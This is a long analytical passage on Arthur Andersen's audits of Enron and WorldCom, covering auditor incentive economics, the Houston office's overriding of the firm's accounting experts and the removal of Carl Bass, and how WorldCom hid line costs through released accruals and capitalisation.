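Berardino visited Enron's headquarters in February 2001. The directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had not heard about the visit and did not know what it was for. In its hearing exhibits, the subcommittee grouped Andersen's papers on the visit with those on the decision to keep Enron and on the removal of Carl Bass in March. The grouping does not prove that one event led to another, but it makes it harder to see Enron as just another client in a yearly routine.

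Keeping Enron could be justified, because risky companies need auditors too and a firm that resigns gives up its chance to correct the accounts. But the decision made sense only if Andersen was prepared to withhold its signature when necessary and to tell the audit committee its concerns. Within a week, Duncan told the committee that Andersen would give an unqualified opinion. The directors said afterwards that they had given the firm regular chances to speak without management in the room, and that they were shocked by how many concerns it had kept from them.

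### Why a large firm should be able to say no

In her 1981 paper *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo set out the main reason to expect better from a firm like Andersen. The first audit of a company is the most expensive because the auditor has to learn how the company works. A rival would have to pay those learning costs too, and the company would have the trouble of changing auditors. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more than its costs without losing the client.

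The future profit an audit firm expects from keeping a client, beyond what it could earn elsewhere, is called a quasi-rent. Firms may even bid below cost for a new client to get this profit. Once they have the client, its managers can put pressure on them because they would lose the profit if they lost the client.

But an audit firm also earns quasi-rents from its other clients. If the public learns that it signed false accounts for one company, the others may leave or insist on paying less, because its signature is worth less to them. DeAngelo argued that these other quasi-rents act like a security deposit. The more clients a firm has, the more it would forfeit if it cheated for one of them, so the less likely it should be to cheat.

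A simplified version of the argument compares what the auditor can expect from each choice. It uses four quantities:

- q is the quasi-rent from the client.
- r is the chance that refusing to sign would lose the client.
- p is the chance that someone discovers a false opinion.
- L is the loss that follows discovery.

If the auditor refuses, it keeps the client with a chance of 1 − r, so it can expect (1 − r) × q. If it gives in, it keeps the client but risks the loss, so it can expect q − p × L. Giving in pays better when

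r × q > p × L.

The left side is the expected cost of refusing, and the right side is the expected cost of giving in. If refusing carried a 50 percent chance of losing a client worth $10 million, its expected cost would be $5 million. An auditor that would lose $200 million if it gave in and was found out should then refuse unless the chance of being found out is below 2.5 percent.

This leaves out conscience, professional pride and the fear of prison, which keep many auditors honest regardless of the fees. It is useful for identifying who would be tempted if only money and position mattered.

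### The calculation for the whole firm

Berardino defended Andersen on *Meet the Press* in January 2002 by pointing to the firm's size. The finance magazine *CFO* reported that he dismissed the idea that fees had made Andersen less vigilant, calling the firm "a $10 billion organization" and saying that Enron was "a fraction of 1 percent of our fees". *CFO* put the consulting fees at issue at $100 million a year, but that confuses the forecast with the actual payments. Enron paid about half that amount for all of Andersen's work in 2000, and only $27 million of it was for anything besides the audit.

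Berardino's arithmetic was right for the money Andersen had actually received. Andersen's worldwide revenue was roughly $9.3 billion in its 2001 financial year, and the $52 million Enron paid it in 2000 was about 0.56 percent of that. The two periods differ slightly, but no plausible correction would bring Enron close to 2 percent of the firm's revenue. At $100 million a year, Enron's share would have been just over 1 percent.

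Revenue differs from quasi-rent because much of it goes on salaries and offices, and Andersen could have moved its Enron staff to other work. This may not matter much for a rough comparison. If Enron was about as profitable as Andersen's other clients and would have stayed about as long, the ratio of q to L is about the same as the ratio of the revenues.

If refusing to sign was certain to lose Enron, and discovery would destroy the firm, signing would have made financial sense only if the chance of discovery was below 0.56 percent, or about one in 180. If discovery would instead cost Andersen a tenth of its business, the threshold would be 5.6 percent. Bankers, lawyers and dozens of employees handled Enron's structures, which depended on a share price that could fall at any time. It is hard to believe that anyone who understood them would have put the chance of discovery below one in 180.

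For the firm as a whole, then, DeAngelo's argument points to refusal, and giving in to Enron was a terrible bet.

### The calculation for Houston and for Duncan

The people who make such a decision within a firm can have different interests from the firm as a whole. In a 2002 paper that Baird and Picker include in their course materials, Columbia law professor Jeffrey Gordon compared Andersen to the investment banks of the 1980s. Bankers there made loans large enough to endanger their own firms because they would collect a success fee if a deal worked, while the whole firm would bear the loss if it failed. The banks would have been rational to stop them. Economists call this problem moral hazard, and Gordon thought that the value of an audit firm's reputation depends on how well the firm controls moral hazard internally. He called Andersen's failure foreseeable.

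Relative to its size, the Houston office stood to lose much more from Enron's departure than Andersen as a whole did. If an office earns $260 million a year, $52 million of it from one client, that client provides 20 percent of the office's revenue but only about half a percent of the firm's. Losing the client would mean fewer promotions at the office and perhaps redundancies. But if the client's accounts turn out to be false, the firm's other offices share the cost of the lawsuits and the damage to the firm's reputation.

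Andersen had thousands of other clients, but Duncan's standing in the firm depended on Enron. If Andersen lost Enron because he had refused to sign something, his colleagues would know it was his decision. By keeping the client happy, he could hope to follow Goddard, who had led the Enron team before becoming head of the Houston office.

For someone in that position, q and L can be close to the same size. If he refuses and the client leaves, he loses the job that made him important. If he gives in and someone finds out, he loses that job as well. When q equals L, they cancel out, and the condition for giving in becomes

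r > p.

The partner then only has to compare the chance that he would lose his position by refusing with the chance that he would be caught. If being caught would also end his career and expose him to lawsuits, L is larger than q, but perhaps only a few times larger, whereas for the firm it is 180 times larger.

The table compares the firm, the imaginary office and an engagement partner, assuming a 50 percent chance that refusal loses the client. Only the firm's figures come from Andersen. For the firm and the office, the table also assumes the worst case, in which discovery destroys all their business.

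| Who decides | Lost if the client leaves | Lost if someone discovers the false opinion | Giving in pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole firm | $52 million a year | $9.3 billion a year | 0.28% |
| Office with revenue of $260 million | $52 million a year | $260 million a year | 10% |
| Engagement partner | His position | Twice the value of his position | 25% |

A partner's r may also be higher than the firm's. Replacing an audit firm is expensive and makes investors suspicious. Asking the firm for a different partner is much easier, and Enron had shown with Bass that it could get one person removed while keeping Andersen. The partner would then lose everything the account had brought him, even though the firm would lose nothing.

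Partners share in their firm's profits, which gives each of them some reason to protect it. In a large partnership, though, each share is small. If 1,000 partners divided a $1 billion loss equally, each would pay $1 million. That is a lot of money, but the partner who caused the loss would pay no more than the others, and he would weigh that $1 million against losing his own position.

At the hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Destruction of Enron-Related Documents by Andersen Personnel* (2002), Representative John Dingell asked whether the shredding and the "accounting shenanigans" were the work of individuals "intent on protecting their own careers and futures". He also asked whether the company as a whole had thought itself above the law. Duncan invoked his constitutional right not to testify, so the committee did not hear his answer.

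### Why the firm did not protect itself

A firm that knows its local partners face the wrong incentives can have other people check their decisions. Andersen had a Professional Standards Group that could do this. The group did not depend on a single client, and it objected to parts of the Raptor accounting, as one would expect if the problem was mainly in the Houston office.

But the February 2001 meeting fits that explanation less well. The firm could have put its own interests above the Enron team's there, yet the executives who took part chose to keep Enron with a list of its problems in front of them. Several things could have led them to do so even if they cared only about Andersen.

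Andersen's executives may have thought that discovery was unlikely, or that there was nothing to discover. The formula assumes the auditor knows the accounts are false. The executives could instead have believed that Enron's accounting was aggressive but defensible, and p would then have seemed close to zero. It is easy to believe this about a client that pays you $1 million a week. This bias is harder to prevent than deliberate cheating because nobody involved thinks they are taking a bribe.

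They may also have expected L to be much smaller than it turned out to be, because Andersen had survived earlier scandals. Connecticut investigated it in 1993 over its work for Colonial Realty, a property company, and accused it of destroying documents. Andersen settled for $3.5 million before the state brought charges, according to reports cited by CFO. Enron paid the firm that much in less than a month. At the House hearing, Representative James Greenwood mentioned Andersen's "recent and embarrassing experience" with its audit of Waste Management. A firm that has survived such cases may come to see them as an ordinary business expense.

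Even after Enron collapsed, it was not obvious that a bad audit alone would destroy Andersen. The firm was finished by an indictment for obstruction of justice, and the executives at the meeting could not have included a mass shredding of documents in their estimate of the risk. DeAngelo's argument depends on auditors expecting a large loss in advance, since a loss they don't expect can't deter them.

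DeAngelo's security deposit also depends on what other clients want. Investors prefer a strict auditor, but managers chose the auditor. Some managers surely wanted a firm with a good name because it reassured lenders, while others may have preferred one that would help them get around the rules. If enough managers prefer the second kind, a firm that is strict with Enron could lose business elsewhere, and its other clients no longer work as a deposit.

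Refusing also gets harder over time. An auditor who objects to a deal in its third year risks losing the client, just as in the first year, but must also explain why the first two opinions were wrong. In the formula, refusing then carries some of the risk of L too, because it may expose the earlier mistake. Andersen had approved Chewco in 1997 and the Rhythms hedge in 1999, so when Enron brought it the Raptors in 2000, a strict reading of the rules could have raised awkward questions about its past work.

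### Would the audit fee alone have been enough?

Many critics blamed Andersen's consulting, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended a ban on consulting and internal audit work for audit clients. Without the non-audit services, Enron would still have paid Andersen about $25 million a year. That is 48 percent of what it actually paid, and more than enough to make it an important client for any office.

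Consulting may have increased the pressure on Andersen, partly because a client's managers can threaten to cancel consulting work more credibly than they can threaten to replace their auditor. A US company that replaces its auditor has to announce the change and disclose certain disagreements, which may alarm investors. Hardly anyone notices if it cancels a consulting contract.

The formula can show this if each kind of fee gets its own r. Suppose that refusing to sign has a 10 percent chance of losing the $25 million audit and a 50 percent chance of losing the $27 million of other work. The expected cost of refusing is $2.5 million for the audit plus $13.5 million for the other work, or $16 million. The other work is about half of the fees but accounts for 84 percent of the pressure to sign. If both chances were the same, it would account for only 52 percent. These chances are invented,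 and one case isn't enough to tell which assumption is closer to the truth. Researchers can at least test, across many companies, whether auditors who sell more consulting do worse audits.

A ban would also have dealt with self-review. Andersen would not have audited deals it had been paid to design, and someone else would have done Enron's internal audits. These are benefits even if the fees did not affect anyone's judgement.

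It would have done less for an engagement partner in Duncan's position. When losing the client and being found out would harm him about equally, the condition is r > p, which doesn't depend on the size of the fee. His career would still have depended on a $25 million audit, and Enron's managers could still have asked Andersen to replace him.

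## How did the Houston office override the firm's own accounting experts?

Andersen's Professional Standards Group (PSG) could tell an audit team that the accounting was wrong, but it could not stop the team from approving the accounts. The Houston team went against the PSG's advice on Enron, most clearly in early 2001, when it overrode two of the firm's leading experts on the accounting for the Raptors. Enron then complained about one of them, Carl Bass, and Andersen took him off its Enron work. But the PSG is known to have objected to only some of Enron's accounting, so giving it a veto would probably have prevented only some of the damage.

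### An adviser without a veto

John Stewart, a member of the PSG, was Andersen's director of US accounting standards. According to Accountancy Age's *Andersen executives linked to Enron case*, he also sat on the Emerging Issues Task Force, a committee of the body that sets US accounting rules. That committee had issued guidance on when a company could leave a special purpose entity (SPE) out of its accounts, so few people were better placed to judge how the rules applied to Enron. Benjamin Neuhausen, another PSG member, worked in Chicago, and Bass was a partner in Houston.

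An audit team could take a hard question to the PSG, which provided "accounting advice and guidance", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. The team then made its own decision under the regional practice director's oversight, so the Houston office could approve accounting that the PSG had rejected.

This arrangement had a reasonable basis. The engagement partner was responsible for the audit opinion and knew the client far better than an expert who had read a summary of one deal. The experts also depended on others for their facts. Bass and Stewart later told Neal Batson, the bankruptcy court's examiner, that they had not known Enron's officers had secretly guaranteed some outside investors' money, and that they would not have approved the accounting if they had (Batson 2003, *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*). Still, the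 arrangement left the final decision to the office that would lose the most if Enron changed auditors.

When federal prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, they said the Enron team had "directly contravened" the accounting that the firm's Professional Standards Group (PSG) had approved. That wording implies the team broke a rule, but if the PSG only gave advice, David Duncan, the partner who led the team, was free to reject it, and more of the blame belongs to the firm for giving him that freedom.

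*When Foxes Guard the Hen House* (Frank, 2002), a reader's letter in the Journal of Accountancy, called Andersen the only national firm that let a local office override its accounting experts. Frank, an accountant in California, cited no other firm's policy. The Enron disputes support what he wrote about Andersen, but his letter is weak evidence about other firms. Even a head office with a formal veto might not use it against one of its largest clients.

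### The first objections, in 1999

The PSG had doubts about Fastow's partnerships before the first one had done any business with Enron. On 28 May 1999 Neuhausen emailed Duncan about the plan for LJM1, the partnership that would hedge Enron's shares in Rhythms NetConnections. He listed several accounting obstacles. Apart from these, he called it a "terrible" idea for the chief financial officer to manage such an entity, and asked why "any director in his or her right mind" would approve it. He also warned that Enron would have to disclose its deals with the partnership every year.

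Enron's board approved the plan a month later, and Andersen wrongly let Swap Sub, the entity that held the hedge, stay out of Enron's accounts. Correcting that error cut Enron's 1999 income by about $95 million, judging by the difference between that year's total reduction and the part that the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy attributed to Chewco and JEDI. But Andersen blamed the error on its team's valuations. Neuhausen's email shows that an expert had warned Duncan about the deal, but not that Duncan overruled him on that point.

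Bass's trouble with Enron began in 1999. He later testified that Andersen took him off the audit of an Enron subsidiary that year because the company found him "too rule-oriented", as Fox News reported from the trial. In December he wrote to a superior in Chicago about another transaction: "I do not know if he knows how much we cannot support this." The Fox News report that quotes this email does not identify the transaction or the man Bass meant, so the effect on the accounts is unclear.

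### The Blockbuster gain

In 2000 Enron wanted to record a gain of about $50 million on a venture with Blockbuster, the video rental chain, to offer films on demand. Bass and his superior in Chicago "had expressed some concern about this deal", as Bass reminded him in an email the following year. Enron's "proposed accounting nonetheless was sustained."

The gain equaled about 5 percent of the $979 million in net income that Enron reported for 2000. It was small compared with the Raptors, but large enough to matter to a company that worked hard to meet investors' expectations. The episode is weaker evidence of an override than the Raptor disputes, because "some concern" could mean anything from a firm objection to a request for more information.

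### The dispute over the Raptors

Enron used the Raptors to offset losses on its investments, but the four entities had little to pay with except Enron's own shares. Bass was uncomfortable with this use of Enron's stock, and in an email he admitted to "a jaded view of these transactions". He wrote that he understood Enron should otherwise have reported a $100 million loss on an internet investment. He also described risks, several of which came true.

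The sharpest dispute came in early 2001, when two of the four Raptors could no longer pay what they owed Enron. Enron wanted to assess all four together, so that the two healthy ones could cover the other two. Suppose two entities each owe a company $100 million, and one has $60 million and the other $140 million. If the company assesses them separately, it has to record a $40 million loss on the first. If it can assess them together, they have $200 million to pay a $200 million debt, and it records no loss.

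Duncan argued for Enron's approach before the firm's Professional Standards Group. Stewart and Bass rejected it, concluding that nothing in the plan removed the requirement to report the entities separately. Neuhausen testified that Duncan's team disregarded their advice, and he thought Duncan had "pushed to excess on aggressive interpretation". A partner who asks his firm's experts to accept a client's preferred treatment acts as the client's advocate, a recognised threat to an auditor's independence.

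Bass testified that the team also approved a different way of handling the failing Raptors, which he opposed because it was not a "substantive fix". This was probably the March 2001 restructuring, in which Enron supported the entities with more of its own stock. The extra stock could make them solvent on paper, but it brought in no money from outside Enron.

In September and October 2001, Andersen reviewed these events in a series of conference calls. Fox News reported that the firm decided Bass had been right and told Enron it needed to restate its accounting for the Raptors. Enron was closing the Raptors by then.

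### How large was the loss?

Several figures for the Raptor losses are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Amount | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | A loss on one internet investment | Bass's email |
| $255 million | What the Raptors added to Enron's earnings in the first quarter of 2001 | Powers and colleagues |
| $300 million | The loss that grouping the Raptors would help Enron avoid in that quarter | Neuhausen's testimony |
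| $467 million | The $504 million loss that Enron would have reported without the restructuring, less the $36.6 million it did report | Powers and colleagues |

Bass's $100 million figure concerns only one investment. The $255 million figure compares Enron's reported earnings with what they would have been if the Raptors had never existed, so it leaves out losses from earlier quarters that the Raptors were obliged to cover but could no longer pay.

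Only the last two figures conflict. They may differ because Neuhausen was using an estimate from earlier in the quarter, when Enron's shares were worth more. Or his figure may be after tax. At the 35 percent US corporate tax rate of the time, a $467 million pre-tax loss comes to about $304 million after tax, close to his figure. But Enron's later $710 million charge for closing the Raptors reduced its tax by only 23 percent of the charge, so the match may be a coincidence.

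Either amount was large. Enron reported pre-tax earnings of $536 million for the quarter, and a $300 million loss would have removed more than half of that.

### The memos that recorded agreement

The Houston team wrote memos about its accounting decisions for Andersen's files. Some wrongly recorded that Bass supported aspects of the Raptors. In the autumn of 2001 the team replaced these with corrected versions that included his objections.

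The concurring partner and the practice director relied on the files to check the team's work, so reading in these memos that the PSG had agreed would have given either of them less reason to investigate. An accurate record that Houston had rejected the experts' advice would have shown them which decisions to examine.

It is unclear whether the team misrepresented Bass deliberately. Someone may have mistaken a partial answer for approval, or assumed that the PSG had changed its mind after a long discussion. But a misunderstanding is less likely when several memos contain the same kind of error and all the errors favour the client.

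The corrections came late. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published as exhibits an Andersen memo from December 1999 on the structure of LJM2 and a version amended on 12 October 2001, four days before Enron announced its large third-quarter loss. By then the original had been on file during two annual audits.

Bass's emails survived. He testified that nobody had suggested he get rid of the records of his disagreement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Partner Denies Orders to Shred*. Without the emails, it would have been much harder to prove that the memos were wrong.

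### How Enron had Bass removed

Enron complained about Bass again in March 2001, this time because he was too "cynical" about its transactions. Duncan's lawyer said Enron's officials had made their complaints to Duncan. An Andersen executive's handwritten notes include the line "Client sees need to replace Carl".

Bass said he had never criticised the Raptors to Enron. He wrote that the complaint left him "perplexed as to how the client even knows I was consulted". Someone else at Andersen had probably told Enron about his advice. The Houston team may have had an innocent reason to do so, such as explaining why an answer was taking so long, but a client that knows which expert is objecting can try to have that expert replaced.

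According to Bass, Duncan appealed to Enron on his behalf, but Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, would not change his mind. Causey had come from Andersen, as had many of his colleagues. Batson counted at least 86 Andersen accountants who moved to Enron between 1989 and 2000. Duncan's appeal counts in his favour, but it also shows how little power he thought he had. Andersen could have told Enron that it did not let clients choose its experts.

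Fox News reported that the PSG itself removed Bass from Enron matters. The Houston office cannot take all the blame, because the experts' own group gave in too. Enron was important to people well beyond Houston. In October 1999, an Andersen colleague congratulated the Enron team on fees of $47 million and growth of 88 percent, which made Enron the firm's largest client "by a wide margin".

Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, visited Enron in February, the month Andersen's executives decided to keep the client and a few weeks before Bass was removed. There is no evidence that Enron mentioned Bass to him, but the visit makes it harder to believe that Andersen's leaders had no chance to learn how Enron felt about its auditors.

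At the trial, Bass said he was upset partly because Enron was so prominent. He also objected to having "a client telling the firm basically who or who not to have" advise its auditors. Any other expert Houston consulted about Enron could now see what might happen to someone who kept objecting.

### What the audit committee heard

Enron's directors said they were told nothing about the removal. Andersen usually sent three partners to discuss Enron's accounting with the audit committee, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations named them as Duncan, Thomas Bauer and Stephen Goddard. All three came from the Houston office, whose decisions the experts had disputed, so they were unlikely to tell the directors about the removal.

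Several members of the committee later told Batson that Andersen had not told them how large the transactions involving "high risk" judgements were. Andersen had prepared a summary for its own use of how much some of these transactions added to Enron's income in 1999 and 2000, but it did not give the summary to the committee. For the February 2001 meeting about keeping Enron as a client, the team used a slide that described what it took to apply the accounting rules to Enron's structured deals as "extreme". A week later, it showed the committee a version that said "significant" instead.

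The directors heard in February 1999 that some practices "push limits", and they may have had more warnings later. Duncan's notes suggest that a year later he told them that others could take a different view of Enron's accounting. In 2001 he may also have said "extreme" aloud, though the slide used milder wording. But in 2000 he reassured the committee that Andersen was "on board with the company's positions or you would hear about them". The directors could reasonably take this to mean that Andersen had settled its doubts. Duncan does not seem to have told them that the people with a different view included experts at his own firm.

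### What a veto would not have stopped

The disputes with the PSG covered only part of what was wrong at Enron. Batson found that six accounting techniques produced virtually all of Enron's reported net income for 2000 and kept about $8.6 billion of debt off its balance sheet. Andersen helped with all six and approved them.

One of the techniques was the "prepay", in which Enron received a large sum in advance for energy it would deliver over several years. Enron reported the money as cash from its operations, but Batson concluded that it was really borrowing. Prepays supplied all of Enron's $1.2 billion operating cash flow in 1999, and $1.5 billion of the reported $4.8 billion in 2000. In both years Andersen suggested that Enron disclose their effect. Enron's managers refused, and Andersen gave way, deciding that the accounts were not misleading without the disclosure.

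The experts could also take a narrow view of their job. In August 1999 a colleague suggested that an accounting result might conflict with the general principles behind the US rules, under which accounts should reflect the economic substance of a deal. Stewart replied that those principles had "little to do with how we in practice respond to day to day questions". He had a point, since the principles were mainly a guide for the people who write the rules and were not binding. But Enron specialised in deals that followed the letter of a rule while hiding their purpose, so an expert who asked only whether a rule allowed a deal might approve many of them.

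The known disputes are also a selective sample, because congressional investigators and prosecutors looked for times when Andersen ignored warnings. Cases where the PSG approved what Enron wanted were less likely to come up at a hearing or trial, so we can't tell from the known disputes how often the group said no.

Batson concluded that a court could find that Andersen had been negligent and that it had knowingly helped Enron's officers mislead investors. He acknowledged that Andersen could defend itself by arguing that Enron's officers had taken part in the wrongdoing. He also found that the officers had often concealed facts from Andersen, but he thought this did not excuse the firm because it had overlooked obvious risks of concealment.

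Andersen's spokesman called the allegations "categorically untrue" and blamed Enron's executives for any fraud, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*. In a February 2002 statement published by Accountancy Age, Andersen had admitted to one error of judgement over a single partnership but insisted that its audits were rigorous.

That admission is hard to reconcile with the report that Andersen had already decided Bass was right about the Raptors. The same statement offers a partial explanation, which is that Andersen did no audits of Enron in 2001. The disputed loss fell in the first quarter of that year, and auditors check quarterly figures much less thoroughly than annual accounts. But Andersen did approve the annual accounts for 2000, when a 45-day guarantee hid the Raptors' shortfall at the end of the year. That guarantee rested on the same idea as the plan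 that Stewart and Bass rejected.

### The case against Bass

Bass had been right about Enron, but before the disputes over the Raptors he had worked on the audits of its 1997 and 1998 accounts, in which Andersen let the company leave out Chewco and JEDI. In 2005 the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy, which licenses accountants in the state, brought a disciplinary case against him and six other former Andersen employees, as it announced in *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005).

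Two administrative judges heard the evidence. The Texas Court of Appeals' *Texas State Board of Public Accountancy v. Carl Bass* (2012) summarises what they found about Bass, Bauer and Patricia Grutzmacher, a manager on the audits:

- All three relied too much on what Enron's managers told them about Chewco, including the claim that its founding documents were unavailable.
- They had access to other documents with evidence that Chewco lacked the outside equity it needed.
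- Bass and Bauer violated professional standards in designing and supervising the audits. They also misjudged how much Chewco mattered, since a shortfall of even one dollar would have made Enron's accounts materially wrong.
- Fraud by Enron's staff or others was not the main reason for these failures.

The judges nevertheless called the three "able auditors". They recommended that Bass and Bauer receive a reprimand, pay a penalty and costs, and keep their licences. The board, which had the final say, revoked both men's licences in June 2008. It argued that a reprimand did not fit such serious violations by people with so much responsibility, and added that Andersen itself had rated the audit as high-risk.

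Many accountants were outraged on Bass's behalf. The CBS News article *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron* quotes Bob Jensen, a retired accounting professor, as saying that Bass "should be given a medal". Wayne Shaw, a professor of corporate governance, said that boards rarely revoke licences over flawed audits unless the accountants were complicit or completely disregarded the rules. The SEC had barred Bauer from practising before it for three years but did not discipline Bass. Bass's later objections are a good reason to doubt that he was unfit to be an accountant, though they do not excuse mistakes in the earlier audits.

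The three went to court, claiming that the board had broken the state's open meetings law by making its decision in private. In April 2010 a trial judge agreed, called the board's process a "charade of deliberation" and declared its orders void. The Court of Appeals reversed her ruling in 2012, holding that the three had not proved their claim about the meetings. It sent the cases back to the trial court, which had not yet ruled on their other objections to the punishments.

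Bass's record suggests that working outside the audit team can affect what an auditor is willing to challenge. He accepted too much of what Enron's managers told him when he was on the team, but fought the Houston office over the Raptors when he was an adviser outside it. But he may have learned from experience, and the problems were different, since Chewco involved missing evidence while the Raptors involved how to apply the rules. Enron had also found him "too rule-oriented" before he joined the PSG, while he was still auditing one of its subsidiaries.

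## Why did Andersen miss the fraud at WorldCom?

Andersen's accountants apparently never saw the entries that mattered at WorldCom, whereas at Enron they had argued about deals they could see. Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's chief financial officer, had his staff take billions of dollars of ordinary running costs out of the profit figures, mostly through very large ledger entries made at headquarters. WorldCom's managers hid these entries, but Andersen made that fairly easy by relying on the company's own controls, accepting what managers told it and putting up with their refusal to let it search the ledger.

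Three directors who had no role at WorldCom during the fraud wrote the fullest account of the audits, *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), for the company's board. They found no evidence that Andersen knew what Sullivan was doing.

### How WorldCom made its costs disappear

A phone company has to pay other companies to carry calls over the parts of a route it doesn't own. When a WorldCom customer in Chicago called Paris, WorldCom owed money to a local company in Chicago and to a French one. These payments, called line costs, made up about half of WorldCom's expenses, and investors watched them as a share of revenue.

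In the late 1990s WorldCom signed long leases for network capacity because it expected traffic to grow quickly. Traffic grew much less than expected, competition pushed prices down, and WorldCom still had to pay for the leases. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive, kept promising investors growth. By early 2001 line costs had risen to about half of revenue, but WorldCom continued to report them as about 42 percent.

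WorldCom's managers used two methods to commit the fraud. Suppose a company has quarterly revenue of $100, line costs of $50 and other costs of $45, so its profit is $5.

- **Releasing accruals.** Bills for line costs can arrive months late. The company therefore estimates what it owes, records the cost at once and sets up a liability called an accrual. If the bills turn out to be $8 lower than it estimated, it can release $8 of the accrual, which reduces the current quarter's costs. WorldCom released accruals without checking whether it still needed the money for bills.
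- **Capitalising costs.** A company that buys a machine records an asset and spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machine. WorldCom did the same with line costs, although accounting rules required it to count them as expenses immediately.

Either method can turn $50 of line costs into $42:

| | Correct accounts | $8 accrual released without support | $8 of line costs capitalised |
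|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Line costs | 50 | 42 | 42 |
| Other costs | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Profit before tax | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| Error on the balance sheet | None | Liabilities $8 too low | Assets $8 too high |

WorldCom released accruals in 1999 and 2000 to cut its reported line costs by about $3.3 billion. Some of these accruals were for taxes and bad debts, which GAAP does not allow a company to use for line costs. By the end of 2000, WorldCom had few accruals left to release.

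In July 2000 an accountant at headquarters suggested capitalising the cost of unused capacity. David Myers, the controller, and Buford Yates, the director of general accounting, rejected the idea because they found no support for it in the accounting rules. Less than a year later they helped Sullivan capitalise these costs. On 17 April 2001 WorldCom's managers still had no way of getting line costs down to the target, but nine days later the company reported line costs of 42 percent of revenue.

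For that quarter, WorldCom reported line costs of $4.108 billion after improper reductions of $771 million. Without the reductions, line costs would have been $4.879 billion, or about 50 percent of revenue. WorldCom continued this for five quarters and later announced that it had wrongly moved $3.852 billion of line costs into asset accounts. Beresford and colleagues give slightly different figures of $3.506 billion in capitalised costs and $377 million in other adjustments. If WorldCom had not capitalised these costs, it would have reported a loss before tax in three of the five quarters. In the first quarter of 2002, capitalising costs turned a loss of $578 million into a profit of $240 million.

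Managers had also inflated revenue, and improper entries came to $9.25 billion in total. The accounting was much simpler than Enron's. Once Andersen learned that the costs had been capitalised, it agreed that this broke the rules.

### A cheap audit of a valuable client

From 1999 through 2001, WorldCom paid Andersen:

- $7.8 million to audit the main company's accounts;
- $6.6 million for audits that other countries required by law;
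- about $50 million for consulting, tax services and support in lawsuits.

About 78 percent of Andersen's fees from WorldCom came from services other than auditing. WorldCom paid $14.4 million for its audits over three years, while Enron paid $25 million for auditing in 2000 alone.

Andersen spent about 15,000 hours on the 2001 audit and charged $2 million. WorldCom's accounting system recorded more than 13.5 million entries that year, so auditors who did nothing but read entries would have had about four seconds for each one. No auditor of a large company reads every entry, so the quality of the audit depended on how Andersen chose what to examine.

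In May 1999 Andersen told WorldCom's audit committee that it billed less than the audit cost, and called the difference a "continuing investment" in the company. The fees fell short of Andersen's internal targets, but a senior officer approved keeping the client. Andersen called WorldCom a "flagship client" and a "crown jewel". WorldCom was one of the firm's 20 largest clients by fees in 2000, and the largest client of the office in Jackson, Mississippi.

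### The highest risk rating and the same tests

Andersen told WorldCom's audit committee in September 2000 that it did not follow the "traditional audit approach". Like many other firms, it did a controls-based audit, with only limited testing of its own. The SEC's chief accountant had warned in October 1999 that the managers in charge of the controls may be the ones committing the fraud, a known weakness of this method.

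A controls-based audit depends heavily on the auditor's assessment of risk. If the auditor overlooks a risk, it may do no testing in that area. Andersen's team had no doubt that WorldCom deserved its "maximum" risk rating. In 1999 the concurring partner wrote, "If this job is not maximum, none are." The team's reasons were WorldCom's volatile industry, its plans for more mergers and its need for a high share price to pay for them.

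The rating required Andersen's team to consult senior partners on significant issues and to hold a special meeting about risk every year. But Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that the rating led to more testing, or that Andersen told the audit committee about it.

Andersen may have missed the fraud because it treated the risk of a failing business separately from the risk of dishonest managers. It never rated the risk of fraud above "moderate", though some of its own scores suggested a higher risk. It rated WorldCom's managers only "fair" on giving auditors access to information and staff, and on their policies for preventing fraud. On one form it listed overly aggressive earnings targets as a significant risk, but on another it recorded no undue emphasis on meeting such targets. It rated management's integrity "low" in 1998 but "good" from 1999.

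In June 2001 the audit team met to think of ways WorldCom's managers could falsify the accounts. The two significant risks it named were capitalising costs improperly and making top-side entries, which headquarters adds after the business units have closed their books. WorldCom had already done both in April as part of its fraud, but the team decided that the risks were unlikely and that its existing tests were enough.

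### Tests that could not find an invented asset

WorldCom normally required a written authorisation before it spent money on a capital project, such as a new cable. Andersen reviewed this approval process, picked a handful of projects under construction and checked one item for each, such as an invoice. These tests could reveal that a real project had cost less than WorldCom claimed, but they had almost no chance of finding an asset with no project behind it. The capitalised line costs had no authorisations, and according to an employee, Myers said this was why Andersen never audited them.

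Andersen could have started from the other end. If it had taken the total capital spending that WorldCom reported and tried to match it to authorised projects, it would have found a large amount with no project behind it. Beresford and colleagues give the figures for 2001, in millions of dollars:

| Quarter of 2001 | Capital spending reported | Capital spending without the line costs | Difference |
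|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,235 | 1,691 | 544 |
| Second | 2,033 | 1,473 | 560 |
| Third | 1,786 | 1,044 | 742 |
| Fourth | 1,785 | 944 | 841 |
| Total | 7,839 | 5,152 | 2,687 |

More than a third of the capital spending that WorldCom reported for the year was really line costs.

Andersen had two conflicting figures in its own working papers that it should have asked about. In the first nine months of 2001, WorldCom moved assets out of its account for unfinished projects as it put them into use. Andersen put the amount at $2.7 billion, but a schedule from WorldCom put it at $5.6 billion. Beresford and colleagues found no sign that anyone had noticed. WorldCom moved about $1.1 billion of capitalised line costs out of that account, which explains at most part of the $2.9 billion difference, but an auditor who asked about the difference might well have found those costs.

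Andersen's tests of accruals also had gaps. It looked at domestic line costs but apparently not at the international accruals that WorldCom managed from the United States. Myers and Yates had staff cut those accruals by more than $1.2 billion between the third quarter of 1999 and the end of 2000. One WorldCom director said Andersen had last asked about international line costs in 1997. The staff who managed those costs often talked about the auditors' lack of interest.

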